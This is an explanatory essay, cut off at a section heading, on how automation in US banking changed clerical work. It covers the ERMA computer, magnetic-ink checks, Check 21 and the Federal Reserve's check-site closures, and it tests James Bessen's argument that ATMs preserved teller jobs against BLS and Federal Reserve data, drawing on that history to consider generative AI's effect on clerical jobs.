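# What the History of Banking Automation Predicts About AI and Clerical Jobs

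## What do bank clerks do, and how can a machine change how many are needed?

Banking automation is the use of machines and software to do work that bank employees used to do by hand. In the United States, it began in the 1950s, when banks started using machines for bookkeeping and check sorting. Banks later automated cash handling, check reading and many lending decisions, and customers now use their phones for much of what once required a branch visit. Most of this work was clerical, meaning it consisted of recording, checking, moving or explaining information. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request and can carry out multi-step office work, can now be used in the same jobs, and the previous seventy years of automation offer some evidence of how it may affect them.

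Bank tellers are the best-known case in that history, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. Some writers use tellers as the standard example of a machine replacing workers, because the automated teller machine (ATM) took over cash handling. The economist James Bessen (2016) drew the reverse lesson in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*. In data that end in 2013, the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2.0 percent a year after 2000, faster than the labor force as a whole, even though ATMs were widespread by then. But the number of tellers later fell by 39 percent, from 544,150 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* to 329,480 fourteen years later in its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

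Either period in this record, taken alone, would support a confident forecast about AI, but the two forecasts would contradict each other. Looking at what clerks do all day, and then doing a little arithmetic, helps show how a single explanation can fit both periods.

### The clerical jobs in a bank

Tellers work at the counter of a bank branch. They count the cash in their drawer at the start of a shift, take deposits, cash checks after confirming the customer's identity and balance, exchange currency, record every transaction, and count the drawer again at the end to check that it balances. According to *Tellers*, an occupational profile from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), they also answer questions about accounts and may suggest a loan or a certificate of deposit. Head tellers set schedules and handle difficult problems, such as errors in a customer's account.

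Bookkeepers post each transaction to the right account, total the accounts, and reconcile figures that disagree. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, clerks who check the books may correct a small transcription error themselves but typically take a major discrepancy to senior staff.

Check processors work in the back office, which handles transactions out of customers' sight. Traditionally, the clerk keys in the amount of each check, and a machine prints it on the check in magnetic ink. The clerk then runs the checks through a sorter that groups them by paying bank. The clerk compares the machine's totals with the list that came with the batch and rechecks every item if the two differ.

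According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Clerks*, loan clerks interview applicants, verify their personal and financial information, and prepare the papers for the appraiser and the closing. Loan officers, who approve loans or recommend approval, are in a separate and much better-paid occupation. Call-center agents answer questions and handle complaints, and the BLS counts them as customer service representatives.

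The table gives employment and pay for these jobs. The figures for lenders come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credit Intermediation and Related Activities*, which covers credit unions, mortgage companies and check cashers as well as banks. Check processors are not listed separately. The closest category is office machine operators, whose totals come from the Bureau's *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail*.

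| Job | BLS category | Jobs at banks and other lenders, 2025 | Median yearly pay there | Jobs in all industries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller | Tellers | 317,340 | $42,920 | 329,480 |
| Call-center agent | Customer service representatives | 153,400 | $48,270 | 2,595,750 |
| Loan clerk | Loan interviewers and clerks | 132,850 | $49,860 | 164,790 |
| Bookkeeper | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | not listed | $50,670 (all industries) | 1,373,680 |
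| Check processor | Office machine operators, except computer | 2,600 (in 2020) | $40,960 (all industries) | 25,800 |

Tellers, customer service representatives and loan clerks together held about 604,000 jobs at lenders, roughly a quarter of the industry's 2.5 million. Every median pay figure in the table is below the national median of $50,980 for May 2025. Loan officers at the same firms earned a median of $76,070.

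About 96 percent of tellers work for lenders, compared with 6 percent of customer service representatives, so a teller who loses a bank job, unlike a call-center agent, mostly cannot look for the same job in another industry. The employment counts are somewhat uncertain. The BLS profiles use a different base from the wage survey and give 339,200 tellers and 1,532,400 bookkeepers. The survey also pools three years of responses, which may make a recent change harder to see.

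### Tasks and jobs

Each of these jobs consists of several tasks, and a machine usually takes over one or two of them. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a different technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). In 2013, Frey and Osborne judged 37 occupations, including bank loan officer, to be fully automatable with the technology of the day. Bessen found that none of the 37 had been fully automated by 2016. Lenders still employed 222,090 loan officers in 2025.

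This is less reassuring than it sounds, since an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the census. But the difference between losing some tasks and losing all of them matters, and Bessen's model shows why. A worker's output per hour is one divided by the total time, in hours, that the tasks take. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a cash deposit takes a teller four minutes: one to identify the customer, one and a half to count the cash, one to record the deposit and half a minute of conversation. A machine that counts the cash instantly cuts the total to two and a half minutes, or 37.5 percent less labor. A second machine that records the deposit saves one more minute, which is 40 percent of the remaining time. More customers still mean more work for tellers as long as tellers do at least one of the tasks, but once machines do them all, a bank can double its customers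 without hiring more tellers.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) distinguishes routine from nonroutine tasks, a distinction economists still use. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It is nonroutine if people don't understand the rules well enough to write them down, even when they do the task easily. One of the paper's examples of a nonroutine task is deciphering scrawled handwriting on a personal check. Much of the nonroutine work in a bank requires judgment, such as settling an unusual dispute or weighing incomplete evidence.

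Most clerical jobs mix the two kinds of work. Counting a drawer and posting a deposit are routine, while calming an angry customer calls for judgment. Some work that seems to require judgment is routine. For example, the BLS describes credit authorizers as deciding whether to approve new credit "based on predetermined standards", which a computer can also apply.

Autor and colleagues predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in the rest. To test this, they combined census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalog of what jobs require. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more analysis and communication. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and it also occurred within occupations whose names had not changed. Counting tellers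 can therefore miss much of how a machine changed their work.

Routine work can also shrink because firms outsource it or send it abroad, as Bessen notes. A routine task is cheap to automate, but the payoff depends on whose time the machine saves, and an hour of an accountant's time is worth more than an hour of a file clerk's. A machine also need not do a task the way a person does. Autor and colleagues pointed out that ATMs took over many teller functions even though they could not verify signatures. The customer's card and code made the signature unnecessary. The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks also changes over time. Generative AI now does some of the work that nobody could program in 2003, without anyone having written down the rules.

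### Four ways a machine changes the number of jobs

Most directly, a machine reduces the labor each transaction needs. For instance, the BLS expects video kiosks to let tellers at one location serve customers at many ATMs. If the number of transactions stayed the same, the bank would need proportionally fewer clerks.

When a machine makes a service cheaper, people may use more of it. One of Bessen's examples is weaving. Over the 19th century, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labor in a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because output grew more than fiftyfold. Cloth had become cheap, and people had owned very little of it. Bessen explains teller jobs similarly, arguing that ATMs made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

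Machines can also leave clerks with new tasks. As software takes over data entry, the BLS expects bookkeepers to spend more of their time analyzing clients' books and pointing out ways to save money. It still projects 6 percent fewer bookkeeping jobs in 2035 than in 2025, so it expects the new work to replace only part of the old.

Finally, work can move to somebody else. A customer who deposits a check by phone does, unpaid, part of what a teller used to do. Bessen does not count this kind of self-service as automation, because the total amount of labor does not necessarily fall and might even rise, but the teller loses that work either way. Work also moves between occupations. When desktop publishing software arrived in the 1980s, graphic designers began composing pages themselves, and typesetters lost the work.

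Bessen tried to measure this last effect across 317 occupations between 1980 and 2013. At the average level of computer use, employment in an occupation grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than it would have without computers. But it grew more slowly when *other* workers in the same industry used computers more, and the net gain was only 0.45 percent a year. These are correlations that use computer use as a proxy for automation, and they cover the whole economy, not just banks. Still, they are consistent with clerks losing work to better-equipped colleagues as well as to machines.

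### When do cheaper transactions create jobs?

Less labor per transaction and more transactions pull in opposite directions. Which one wins depends on three numbers.

The number of jobs is the labor in each transaction times the number of transactions, and for small changes the percentages simply add. Suppose a machine cuts labor per transaction by *x* percent. If labor is a share *s* of the cost of a transaction, the cost falls by *sx* percent. Suppose also that the bank passes the whole saving on to customers, so that the price falls by *sx* percent too. The demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent, so the number of transactions rises by *esx* percent. Adding the two effects gives:

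change in jobs ≈ −*x* + *esx* = −*x*(1 − *es*) percent

Jobs grow only if *es* is greater than 1, which is to say only if *e* is greater than 1/*s*.

If a machine saves 10 percent of the labor in a service where labor is 30 percent of the cost, the price falls by 3 percent. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy 3 percent more, and jobs fall by about 7 percent. To keep jobs level, customers would have to buy about 10 percent more in response to the 3 percent price cut, which takes an elasticity of about 3.3. The common claim that automation adds jobs whenever demand is elastic, meaning that *e* is above 1, holds only if labor is the entire cost. The smaller labor's share, the less the machine lowers the price, and the harder it is for extra sales to make up for the lost work.

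The formula is a rough guide, and several of its assumptions make the machine's effect on jobs look too favorable. Banks may keep part of the saving as profit, and if they pass on only half to customers, the break-even elasticity in the example doubles to about 6.7. If the new machine also adds 1 percent to the cost of a transaction, the price falls by 2 percent instead of 3, and with an elasticity of 1, jobs fall by 8 percent.

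One omission works in the clerks' favor. The formula assumes that the bank uses the same amount of teller service in each transaction as before, but when a teller's time goes further the bank may choose to use more of it, perhaps for longer conversations about loans. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which adds a term:

change in jobs ≈ −*x*(1 − *es* − σ(1 − *s*)) percent

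If σ is 0.5, the loss in the first example falls from 7 percent to 3.5 percent. Bessen's model includes this kind of substitution between occupations.

The formula holds wages constant and ignores new tasks. It works for small changes, but an elasticity that holds for a 3 percent price cut may not hold for a 50 percent one, since people eventually have all the checking accounts they want. It also assumes that demand responds only to price. When customers stop coming to the counter because a phone is more convenient, counter transactions fall regardless of price, and that loss is in addition to any change the formula gives.

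A fall in the number of jobs also does not necessarily mean layoffs. The BLS projects 44,700 fewer teller jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a drop of 13 percent, but it also expects about 26,800 teller openings in an average year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. Banks could therefore make the whole cut by leaving some of those posts empty.

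## What happened to back-office jobs between the first bank computers and the end of paper checks?

The first bank computers took over work from bookkeepers and check clerks, whom customers seldom saw. When a customer deposits a check, the bank must collect the money from the check writer's bank, which must subtract it from the writer's account. In the 1950s, people did nearly all of this by hand, and banks could not find enough workers.

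Americans wrote 3.5 billion checks in 1939 and 8 billion in 1952, according to *Highways of Commerce*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City history of U.S. payments (Medley, 2014). In a typical branch of 40 people, seven spent their days sorting, verifying, filing and bundling checks. Most check clerks were women aged 18 to 24, and turnover was very high. Many banks closed at 2 p.m. so that staff could catch up. Checks had no standard size and no printed account number. Clerks filed accounts alphabetically, so they had to re-sort the files whenever a customer joined or left.

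Bookkeepers posted each check to its account. An experienced one could post 245 accounts an hour, according to SRI's *Banking automation*. SRI, then the Stanford Research Institute, later built the first bank bookkeeping computer. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the U.S. central bank, also collects checks for other banks. Around 1950, its regional banks adopted proof machines, which let one operator sort checks and add up their values at a rate of 1,300 an hour, according to Federal Reserve History's *Check Payments* (2023). The operator still had to read and handle every check.

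### Magnetic ink and ERMA

Bank of America was adding 23,000 checking accounts a month when it turned to SRI in 1950. The engineers first persuaded the bank to identify accounts by number instead of by name, so that new accounts could go at the end of the list. Then they needed a machine to read the numbers on checks. Optical scanners worked in the laboratory but failed on real checks, because banks stamped cancellations and endorsements over the characters. As SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking* explains, the solution was to print the digits in a form people could also read, using ink that contained a magnetizable oxide. The reading head sensed only that ink, so stamps over the digits didn't interfere.

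A sorter took one check at a time from a stack, read a digit and sent the check to the matching bin. The bank's computer, ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting), looked up the account, recorded the deposit or withdrawal, checked for overdrafts and stop-payment orders, and printed the monthly statement. Nearly all of this was routine work as defined in the previous section, because clerks had always done it by fixed rules.

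ERMA could not read check amounts, which customers wrote by hand. Time's *Friend ERMA*, a report on the unveiling, describes operators feeding in checks and punching the dollar amounts on a keyboard. In a period description held by the Computer History Museum (2023), five operators also have keys for the account number, so early operators may have keyed both when a check had no magnetic printing. People kept keying the amounts for decades, until software began to take over the work in the 1990s at banks such as "Cabot Bank", the pseudonym of a large U.S. bank discussed in a later section.

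Sources date these changes differently, partly because they refer to different events. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) places Bank of America's introduction of magnetic ink in the "early 1950s", which is too early. SRI first showed the prototype publicly in September 1955 and demonstrated magnetic reading to the American Bankers Association in July 1956. General Electric then built the production machines. The first passed its acceptance tests on December 31, 1958, according to Thelen's *ERMA*, a history of the machine, and the bank declared the system operational on September 14, 1959.

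SRI's accounts conflict on how quickly the rest arrived. In one, General Electric delivered 32 systems in 1959, while in the other the systems were installed over the following two years. *GE ERMA* (1961), a computer survey by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, lists seven centers with two or three computers each, or 14 to 21 in all, which fits the slower account better. By 1966, 12 centers served all but 21 of the bank's 900 branches.

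Other banks followed quickly once they had a common standard. A committee of the American Bankers Association chose magnetic ink in 1956, five Reserve Banks tested the equipment in 1960, and 98 percent of the checks the Fed processed had the magnetic line by 1967.

### What ERMA did to bookkeepers

At the unveiling, Bank of America's president, S. Clark Beise, told reporters that the machine would cut check-processing time by 80 percent and free some staff for work where a human touch mattered more. Time reported that nine operators could keep the books for 50,000 accounts and replace 50 workers, which would be an 82 percent cut in labor if the 50 had done all the same work. Both estimates come from the bank's publicity for a prototype, four years before the system went into full service.

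The historian Olga Pantelidou writes in *ERMA* that the whole program replaced 2,500 Bank of America bookkeepers, mostly women. The bank may not have laid off that many people, because turnover was so high that it could have cut many of the posts by not replacing people who left, and it also had new branches to staff. Pantelidou argues that paperwork had been holding back the bank's growth and that ERMA let it expand again, with 238 new branches. If each had 40 people, they would have employed about 9,500, almost four times the number of bookkeepers replaced. But California's population was booming, so the bank would probably have opened some of those branches anyway, and the replaced bookkeepers did not necessarily get the new jobs.

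The machine saved less labor than its speed suggests. General Electric said that one production system could read, sort and post 33,000 accounts an hour, about 135 times a bookkeeper's rate. But if nine people did the work of 50, output per worker rose only about 5.6 times, since people still had to prepare the checks, feed the machine and key the amounts.

### Why banks still needed so many check clerks

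The check departments had far more checks to handle each year. In the table, the figures up to 1960 are Medley's counts of checks written. Those for 1971 to 2006 count checks paid and come from the Federal Reserve's *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007). The rest come from the latest edition of its Payments Study, *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Electronic payments here are mainly card payments and automated clearinghouse transfers, such as direct deposit of wages.

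| Year | Checks (billions) | Electronic payments (billions) | Checks as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 3.5 | – | – |
| 1952 | 8 | – | – |
| 1960 | 14.5 | – | – |
| 1971 | 23.0 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 1979 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 1995 | 49.5 | 14.7 | 77% |
| 2000 | 41.9 | 30.6 | 58% |
| 2003 | 37.3 | 44.1 | 46% |
| 2006 | 30.5 | 62.8 | 33% |
| 2015 | 17.0 | 125.4 | 12% |
| 2018 | 13.5 | 159.2 | 8% |
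| 2021 | 11.0 | 193.7 | 5% |
| 2024 | 9.2 | 227.4 | 4% |

Medley reports that jobs at financial institutions grew by 65 percent between 1946 and 1960, compared with 20 percent across the whole economy. Nearly all of that growth came before banks had computers, so it reflects how much labor it took to process paper. It is not evidence that automation did no harm, although people often cite such figures as if they were.

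The Fed's check staff are a better test because we have both staffing and volume figures for the same organization. The Fed's check-processing staff peaked at about 7,500 in 1974, more than a decade after it adopted magnetic ink. The Fed handled 8 billion checks in 1970 and 16 billion in 1980, so if growth was steady, it handled about 10.5 billion in 1974. That is about 1.4 million checks per worker per year, or roughly 700 per working hour.

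By early 2003 the Fed had about 5,000 check workers, based on an announcement that cutting 400 jobs would remove about 8 percent of them (CU Times, *Fed banks announce major cuts in check processing business*, 2003). They handled about 17 billion checks a year, or 3.4 million per worker. Between 1974 and 2003, the labor needed per check fell by almost 60 percent while the number of checks rose by about 60 percent, so the staff shrank by a third. Before 1974, the number of checks had grown fast enough to outweigh the labor the machines saved.

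These rough numbers cast doubt on the claim in Federal Reserve History, citing Medley, that early magnetic ink let each employee process 33,000 checks an hour. In Medley, 33,000 is General Electric's figure for how many accounts one machine could process in an hour. Workers across the whole department averaged about a fiftieth of that in 1974.

The history of checks poorly fits the idea that machines caused the growth in checks by making them cheaper, though the previous section's formula would allow it. Check writing quadrupled between 1939 and 1960, before magnetic ink was in general use, as households opened their first checking accounts. Until 1981, the Fed also charged its member banks nothing to clear a check, so automation could not have lowered that price. Automation let banks handle a volume that would have come anyway, at a time when they were struggling to hire clerks.

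Some of the saved labor also went into faster service. The Fed processed checks at 48 sites in 1979, up from about 23 a decade earlier, partly to shorten the distance checks traveled. Average collection time fell only from about 2.3 days to 1.9.

In 1965 George Mitchell, a Fed governor, predicted that checks would largely be gone within a few years. But check use kept growing into the 1990s, and electronic payments did not overtake checks until 2003.

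### Why checks stayed on paper until 2004

In the late 1980s, banks began developing check imaging, which lets staff and software work from pictures of checks. Cabot Bank installed it in 1994. Clerks could then work from images within a bank, but the paper still had to go to the bank that would pay the check. That bank could insist on the original unless it had agreed to accept something else. A thousand banks would have needed almost half a million separate agreements to exchange only images with one another. So the Fed and private couriers flew millions of checks around the country.

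After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government grounded the planes that carried checks. The Fed kept crediting banks for checks it had not yet collected, and the uncollected total rose from about $700 million on an average day to more than $47 billion. The Fed had proposed changing the rule earlier that year, and in December its chairman, Alan Greenspan, took an updated version to Congress. The main industry opponent was AirNet Systems, an air courier that carried checks. Consumer groups worried about fraud and privacy. The House passed the bill 405–0, and President George W. Bush signed the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, or Check 21, in October 2003. It took effect a year later.

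The act created the "substitute check", a machine-readable printout of a check's image that is legally equivalent to the original. If a customer in California deposits a check drawn on a bank in New York, the California bank can send the image across the country electronically, have it printed near the New York bank, and deliver the printout. The New York bank can still refuse the image and demand paper, but it can no longer demand the original. A bank that would otherwise receive a printout has good reason to accept the image directly, because that saves it from handling paper. The Fed stopped using air couriers in 2009, and by 2010 it was receiving 98.4 percent of its checks electronically.

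### Closing the Federal Reserve's check sites

The Federal Reserve had 45 check-processing locations when it began cutting them in February 2003, according to its *Check Restructuring Initiative at the Reserve Banks*. The first plan reduced them to 32. The Fed then chose four regional sites (Federal Reserve, 2007) and later reduced the plan to two, Cleveland for paper checks and Atlanta for electronic ones (Federal Reserve, 2008). The usual summary, "45 in 2003 and one by 2010", is therefore right for paper processing, but the Fed had two sites in total until 2012, when Atlanta took over both kinds of check.

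The cuts affected many more positions than they eliminated. The 2003 plan eliminated 400 jobs but affected nearly 1,300 positions. A second round, which the Federal Reserve announced in August 2004, affected about 640 positions at the sites it was closing and added about 370 at the remaining sites, a net loss of 270, or 6 percent of the check staff. On paper, more than half of those 640 jobs moved to other sites, but this helped only the workers who could move with them. The Fed offered separation packages, extended medical coverage and help finding new careers.

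The cuts began small but eventually eliminated nearly all of the Reserve Banks' check-clearing jobs. Medley puts the total loss at 5,000, about as many of these jobs as the Fed had in early 2003, although that figure may include jobs cut before then.

The Fed lost check-processing jobs partly because check use was already falling before Check 21. When the Federal Reserve (2003) announced its first closures, eight months before the law passed, it attributed them to the shift from checks to electronic payments. But Americans still made 17 billion check payments in 2015, 46 percent as many as in 2003. If staff had fallen only in step with the national number of checks, the Fed would still have had roughly 2,300 of its 5,000 check workers in 2015. Most of the additional loss probably came from ending the movement of paper, though the split is uncertain because the Fed's share of the check business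 also changed over the period.

The Federal Reserve's electronic check business may now be closing too. In December, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked the public about changing its check services because check use keeps falling, fraud has risen and the equipment needs substantial investment. The options include scaling back or winding down the services, according to American Banker's *Fed seeks comment on future of check services*.

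### Was the 2002 prediction right?

At Cabot Bank, Autor, Levy and Murnane saw how the rule requiring banks to exchange paper checks affected clerical work. Every clerk there could view check images, but the bank still employed people to pack paper checks and send them to other banks, and to the two-thirds of its customers who wanted their canceled checks back. In April 2002, Autor and colleagues predicted that many of these low-skilled packing jobs would disappear if regulators let banks send images instead. They also suggested that competition might push keying and other clerical work to low-wage countries, since keyers could work from images anywhere.

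The first prediction held up well. Congress changed the rule for checks between banks eighteen months later, and within six years there was almost no paper left to pack for other banks. The Fed's figures cover all its check staff, so they do not show how many packers lost their jobs, and commercial banks' packers are harder still to count. But packing jobs could not continue without paper to pack. Autor and colleagues had reason to expect the change in the law, since they cited an account from 2000 of the likely reforms. They correctly saw how much work depended on the rule, but they did not foresee that check volume would also fall, and repeated a Fed projection that it would keep rising.

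The rule mattered less for the canceled checks that went back to customers. Many banks were already sending pictures of the checks with the monthly statement before Check 21 passed, and heard few complaints. Medley quotes a 2003 *American Banker* report in which a Virginia community bank said it had lost two customers out of 6,000 accounts over the change, and that one had come back. Customers at Cabot may have chosen paper mostly because the bank offered it.

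The evidence for offshoring is much weaker. Autor and colleagues' only example of keying work moving was SunTrust, which sent images from many of its sites to a particularly efficient operation near Atlanta. This showed that distance no longer mattered, but the jobs stayed in the United States. There is no good count of check-keying jobs that later went abroad. Software was also removing the work that might have moved. By 1999 Cabot's system could already read the amount on 57 percent of checks, and today customers who deposit checks by phone usually type in the amount themselves.

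The rule on returning paper probably preserved some packing and transport jobs for about a decade after imaging became practical. It did not protect clerks whose work stayed inside one bank, because the bank could automate that work without anyone else's permission. Congress did not keep the rule to save those packing and transport jobs. Banks wanted the rule changed, and the strongest opposition came from a company that transported checks by air.

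## Why did teller jobs hold up through the spread of ATMs and fall after 2010?

ATMs took over two of the teller's most visible tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits, whereas magnetic ink and check imaging changed work that customers never saw. Chemical Bank installed the first ATM in the United States on Long Island in 1969, according to economist Timothy Taylor's 2015 Conversable Economist post, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers*. The country had about 100,000 ATMs by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015.

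Teller jobs grew, slowly at times, until about 2007, and have fallen by 46 percent since. The best-known explanation for the growth is Bessen's, that ATMs made branches cheaper to run and so led banks to open more of them. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. Rising incomes and looser laws on branching can account for the new branches without ATMs, and most of the growth in teller jobs came either before ATMs were common or after their numbers had begun to level off. Teller jobs then fell because customers needed the counter less and less. Phones were a large part of the reason, though probably not in the first few years.

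### Bessen's explanation

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gave two reasons why teller jobs survived the spread of ATMs. Banks opened more branches to compete for customers, and the tasks ATMs could not do became more valuable. Banks wanted tellers to get to know their customers, especially small business owners, and to sell them profitable services. As handling cash became less important, tellers became part of what banks called the "relationship banking team".

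The article has no figures on how many tellers took up selling or how much of their day it filled. The change also depended on the bank. *It's Not Just the ATMs* found that two American banks followed different strategies for their lower-skill jobs, with different results for tellers.

Bessen concluded that new branches had preserved teller jobs, based on two figures. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. But together these figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent, since the average branch kept 65 percent of its tellers and 0.65 × 1.43 is about 0.93. Branches would have had to increase by about 54 percent to keep the number of tellers level.

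On these numbers, the fall in staffing per branch alone would have cut teller jobs by 35 percent over 16 years, but new branches offset most of that loss and held it to 7 percent. Because some loss remained, new branches cannot explain why the national count of tellers rose.

### What the two figures measure

Bessen's figures of 20 and 13 probably come from a Federal Reserve working paper that has the same numbers, Hannan and Hanweck's *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (2008), which covers more than 2,000 local banking markets. In that paper, however, they are the numbers of all employees in the average urban branch of a commercial bank, including managers and loan officers as well as tellers. Hannan and Hanweck estimated these averages from census data that group bank offices by size, and they left out offices with more than 100 employees, which were probably headquarters.

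A rough check shows that 13 cannot be the number of tellers per branch. The United States had about 99,500 bank branches at the peak, shortly after the 2008 financial crisis. At 13 tellers each, they would have employed about 1.3 million people, more than twice the 608,000 tellers that employers reported in 2007. These data therefore don't show how far ATMs reduced the number of tellers in a branch.

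The 43 percent figure covers only commercial banks and apparently runs to 2006, not 2004. Savings associations, which took deposits and mainly made home loans, were closing branches or selling them to commercial banks during the same years. When Hannan and Hanweck counted both kinds of institution, urban branches grew by only 13 percent, so much of the boom was existing branches changing owners.

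The figures fit Bessen's account considerably less well when savings associations are counted along with commercial banks. Savings associations had smaller branches, with about 13 employees in 1988 and 12 in 2004. Suppose commercial banks owned 70 percent of urban branches in 1988 (the paper does not give the share). Every 100 urban branches would then have had about 1,790 employees in 1988. By 2004 there would have been 113 branches with about 1,460 employees, a fall of 19 percent. The rural figures for commercial banks alone also imply a fall of 19 percent, because the average branch shrank from 22 employees to 14 while the number of branches grew by 27 percent.

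So branch staff as a whole probably shrank. Teller numbers could still have risen for two reasons that have little to do with branches becoming cheaper to run. Tellers may have become a larger share of branch staff, for example because banks moved bookkeeping into central offices. Credit unions, which Hannan and Hanweck did not count, may also have hired more tellers.

### Counting tellers in one series

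Writers on this subject often combine teller counts from different surveys, which can make a fall look like a rise. The BLS alone publishes several counts. Its employer survey counts all full-time and part-time teller jobs. Its employment projections also count all jobs, but on a slightly different base, and give 560,000 tellers in 2010 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) and 339,200 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics). Its household survey provides a separate count of people who work full time as tellers, which the St. Louis Fed republishes as FRED's *Employed full time* (2026).

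The middle column of the table uses only the employer survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages*, in its editions for 2002, May 2003, May 2004, May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2025. The last column gives the full-time count for comparison.

| Year | All teller jobs (employer survey) | Compared with 2007 | Full-time tellers only (household survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
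| 2002 | 526,750 | −13% | 279,000 |
| 2003 | 538,890 | −11% | 275,000 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | −9% | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | – | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −10% | 283,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | −30% | 225,000 |
| 2025 | 329,480 | −46% | 183,000 |

The two series are far apart in level, mainly because many tellers work part time, but both fell by about 46 percent between 2007 and 2025. In the employer survey, teller jobs fell by about 2.7 percent a year both from 2007 to 2011 and from 2011 to 2020, then by 4.9 percent a year after 2020. Since the survey pools three years of responses, its May 2020 figure mostly describes banks before the pandemic. The full-time series comes from a smaller survey and jumps around more. For instance, it rose from 209,000 in 2017 to 240,000 in 2018, which is unlikely to be a real hiring boom.

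The 2.0 percent annual growth that Bessen reported for the years after 2000 comes from yet another count. Bessen added up the hours that tellers reported in census surveys and divided by 2,080, the hours in a year of full-time work, so two half-time tellers count as one. This full-time equivalent series grew 1.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2010. But by 2013 it had fallen to 265,000, below its 2000 level, so the growth Bessen described was probably already disappearing when the paper came out in 2016.

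In a June 2011 interview, President Obama cited ATMs as an example of how businesses had learned to operate with far fewer workers. Conversable Economist responded, using Bessen's data, that the number of tellers had risen as ATMs spread. That was true over the decades, but employers had cut about 64,000 teller jobs in the four years before the interview.

### When did the number of tellers grow?

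The number of U.S. tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) gives two points in between, 500,000 in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002. The rise is usually reported as a single figure, but these points divide it into three periods: 1970 to 1985, 1985 to 2002, and 2002 to 2010. The numbers are second-hand and may not all come from the same survey, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

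Around two-thirds of the increase in teller jobs came between 1970 and 1985, when the country had few ATMs, reaching only 60,000 by the end of that period. Banks were growing quickly then for other reasons, and Bessen attributed part of the surge in total bank employment to deregulation.

The number of ATMs then grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers grew by about 5 percent. The US population grew by 21 percent between 1988 and 2005, so there were fewer tellers for each customer. Banks were handling more business with almost the same number of tellers, as one would expect if ATMs were taking over part of the work.

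Teller jobs grew by 15 percent between 2002 and 2007, faster than at any time since the early 1980s. The ATM boom was largely over by then, as the number of ATMs rose only from 352,000 to about 400,000 over the next 13 years. Something other than new ATMs probably drove the hiring.

ATMs could still have had an effect despite the timing, because banks might take years to redesign their branches around a machine. Branches that opened in 2005 could reflect savings from ATMs installed in 1995. But anyone who cites the doubling from 1970 to 2010 as evidence that ATMs created teller jobs is counting roughly 200,000 jobs that existed before most of the ATMs did.

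### Did ATMs cause the growth in branches?

The main rival explanation is that many states, from the 1970s on, gradually removed legal limits on where banks could open branches. Illinois had strict limits, and after it relaxed them, the number of banking offices in the state rose by about 66 percent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 percent for commercial bank offices nationwide.

Hannan and Hanweck estimated the effect of these laws by comparing each market with itself over time and removing changes that affected every market in the same year. When a state first allowed banks to open branches anywhere within its borders, urban markets ended up with about 10 percent more branches than they would otherwise have had, and rural markets with about 5 percent more. The urban effect is sizable compared with the 13 percent total growth in urban branches, but it cannot explain most of that growth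 because some states had dropped their limits before 1988 and had no further gain to make.

Income and population mattered more. In urban markets, a 10 percent larger population was associated with 7 percent more branches, and 10 percent higher income per person with 6 percent more. Between 1988 and 2005, the country's population grew by 21 percent and its real disposable income by nearly 66 percent, or about 37 percent per person. Applying the urban estimates to this national growth gives expected branch growth of about 38 percent, almost three times the actual 13 percent.

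This calculation is crude because it applies estimates from differences between local markets to the whole country, but its result fits poorly with Bessen's account. If ATMs had led banks across the country to open many more branches, there should have been more branches than income and population alone would predict. There were far fewer. Lower interest rates and the savings and loan crisis may have reduced the number of branches by more than ATMs increased it, but the totals can also be explained without any ATM effect.

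Among 87 urban areas, those where traffic worsened fastest also gained more branches, presumably because people wanted a bank closer by. The average rush-hour traveler in the 87 areas was delayed 16 hours in 1982 and 46 hours in 2002. Hannan and Hanweck estimate that an increase of that size is associated with about 9 percent more branches, nearly as large a difference as the one associated with statewide branching. Markets where a few banks held most of the deposits had fewer branches.

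One of Hannan and Hanweck's results does fit Bessen's explanation. Markets whose branch numbers grew fastest also had the largest reductions in staff per branch. The researchers suggested that banks may want more branches when each needs fewer people, which is Bessen's mechanism. But they also suggested that new branches, such as small supermarket counters, may need fewer people than old ones, so opening them would lower average staff per branch. They did not measure ATMs and made no claim about which change caused the other.

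### How strongly would banks have had to respond?

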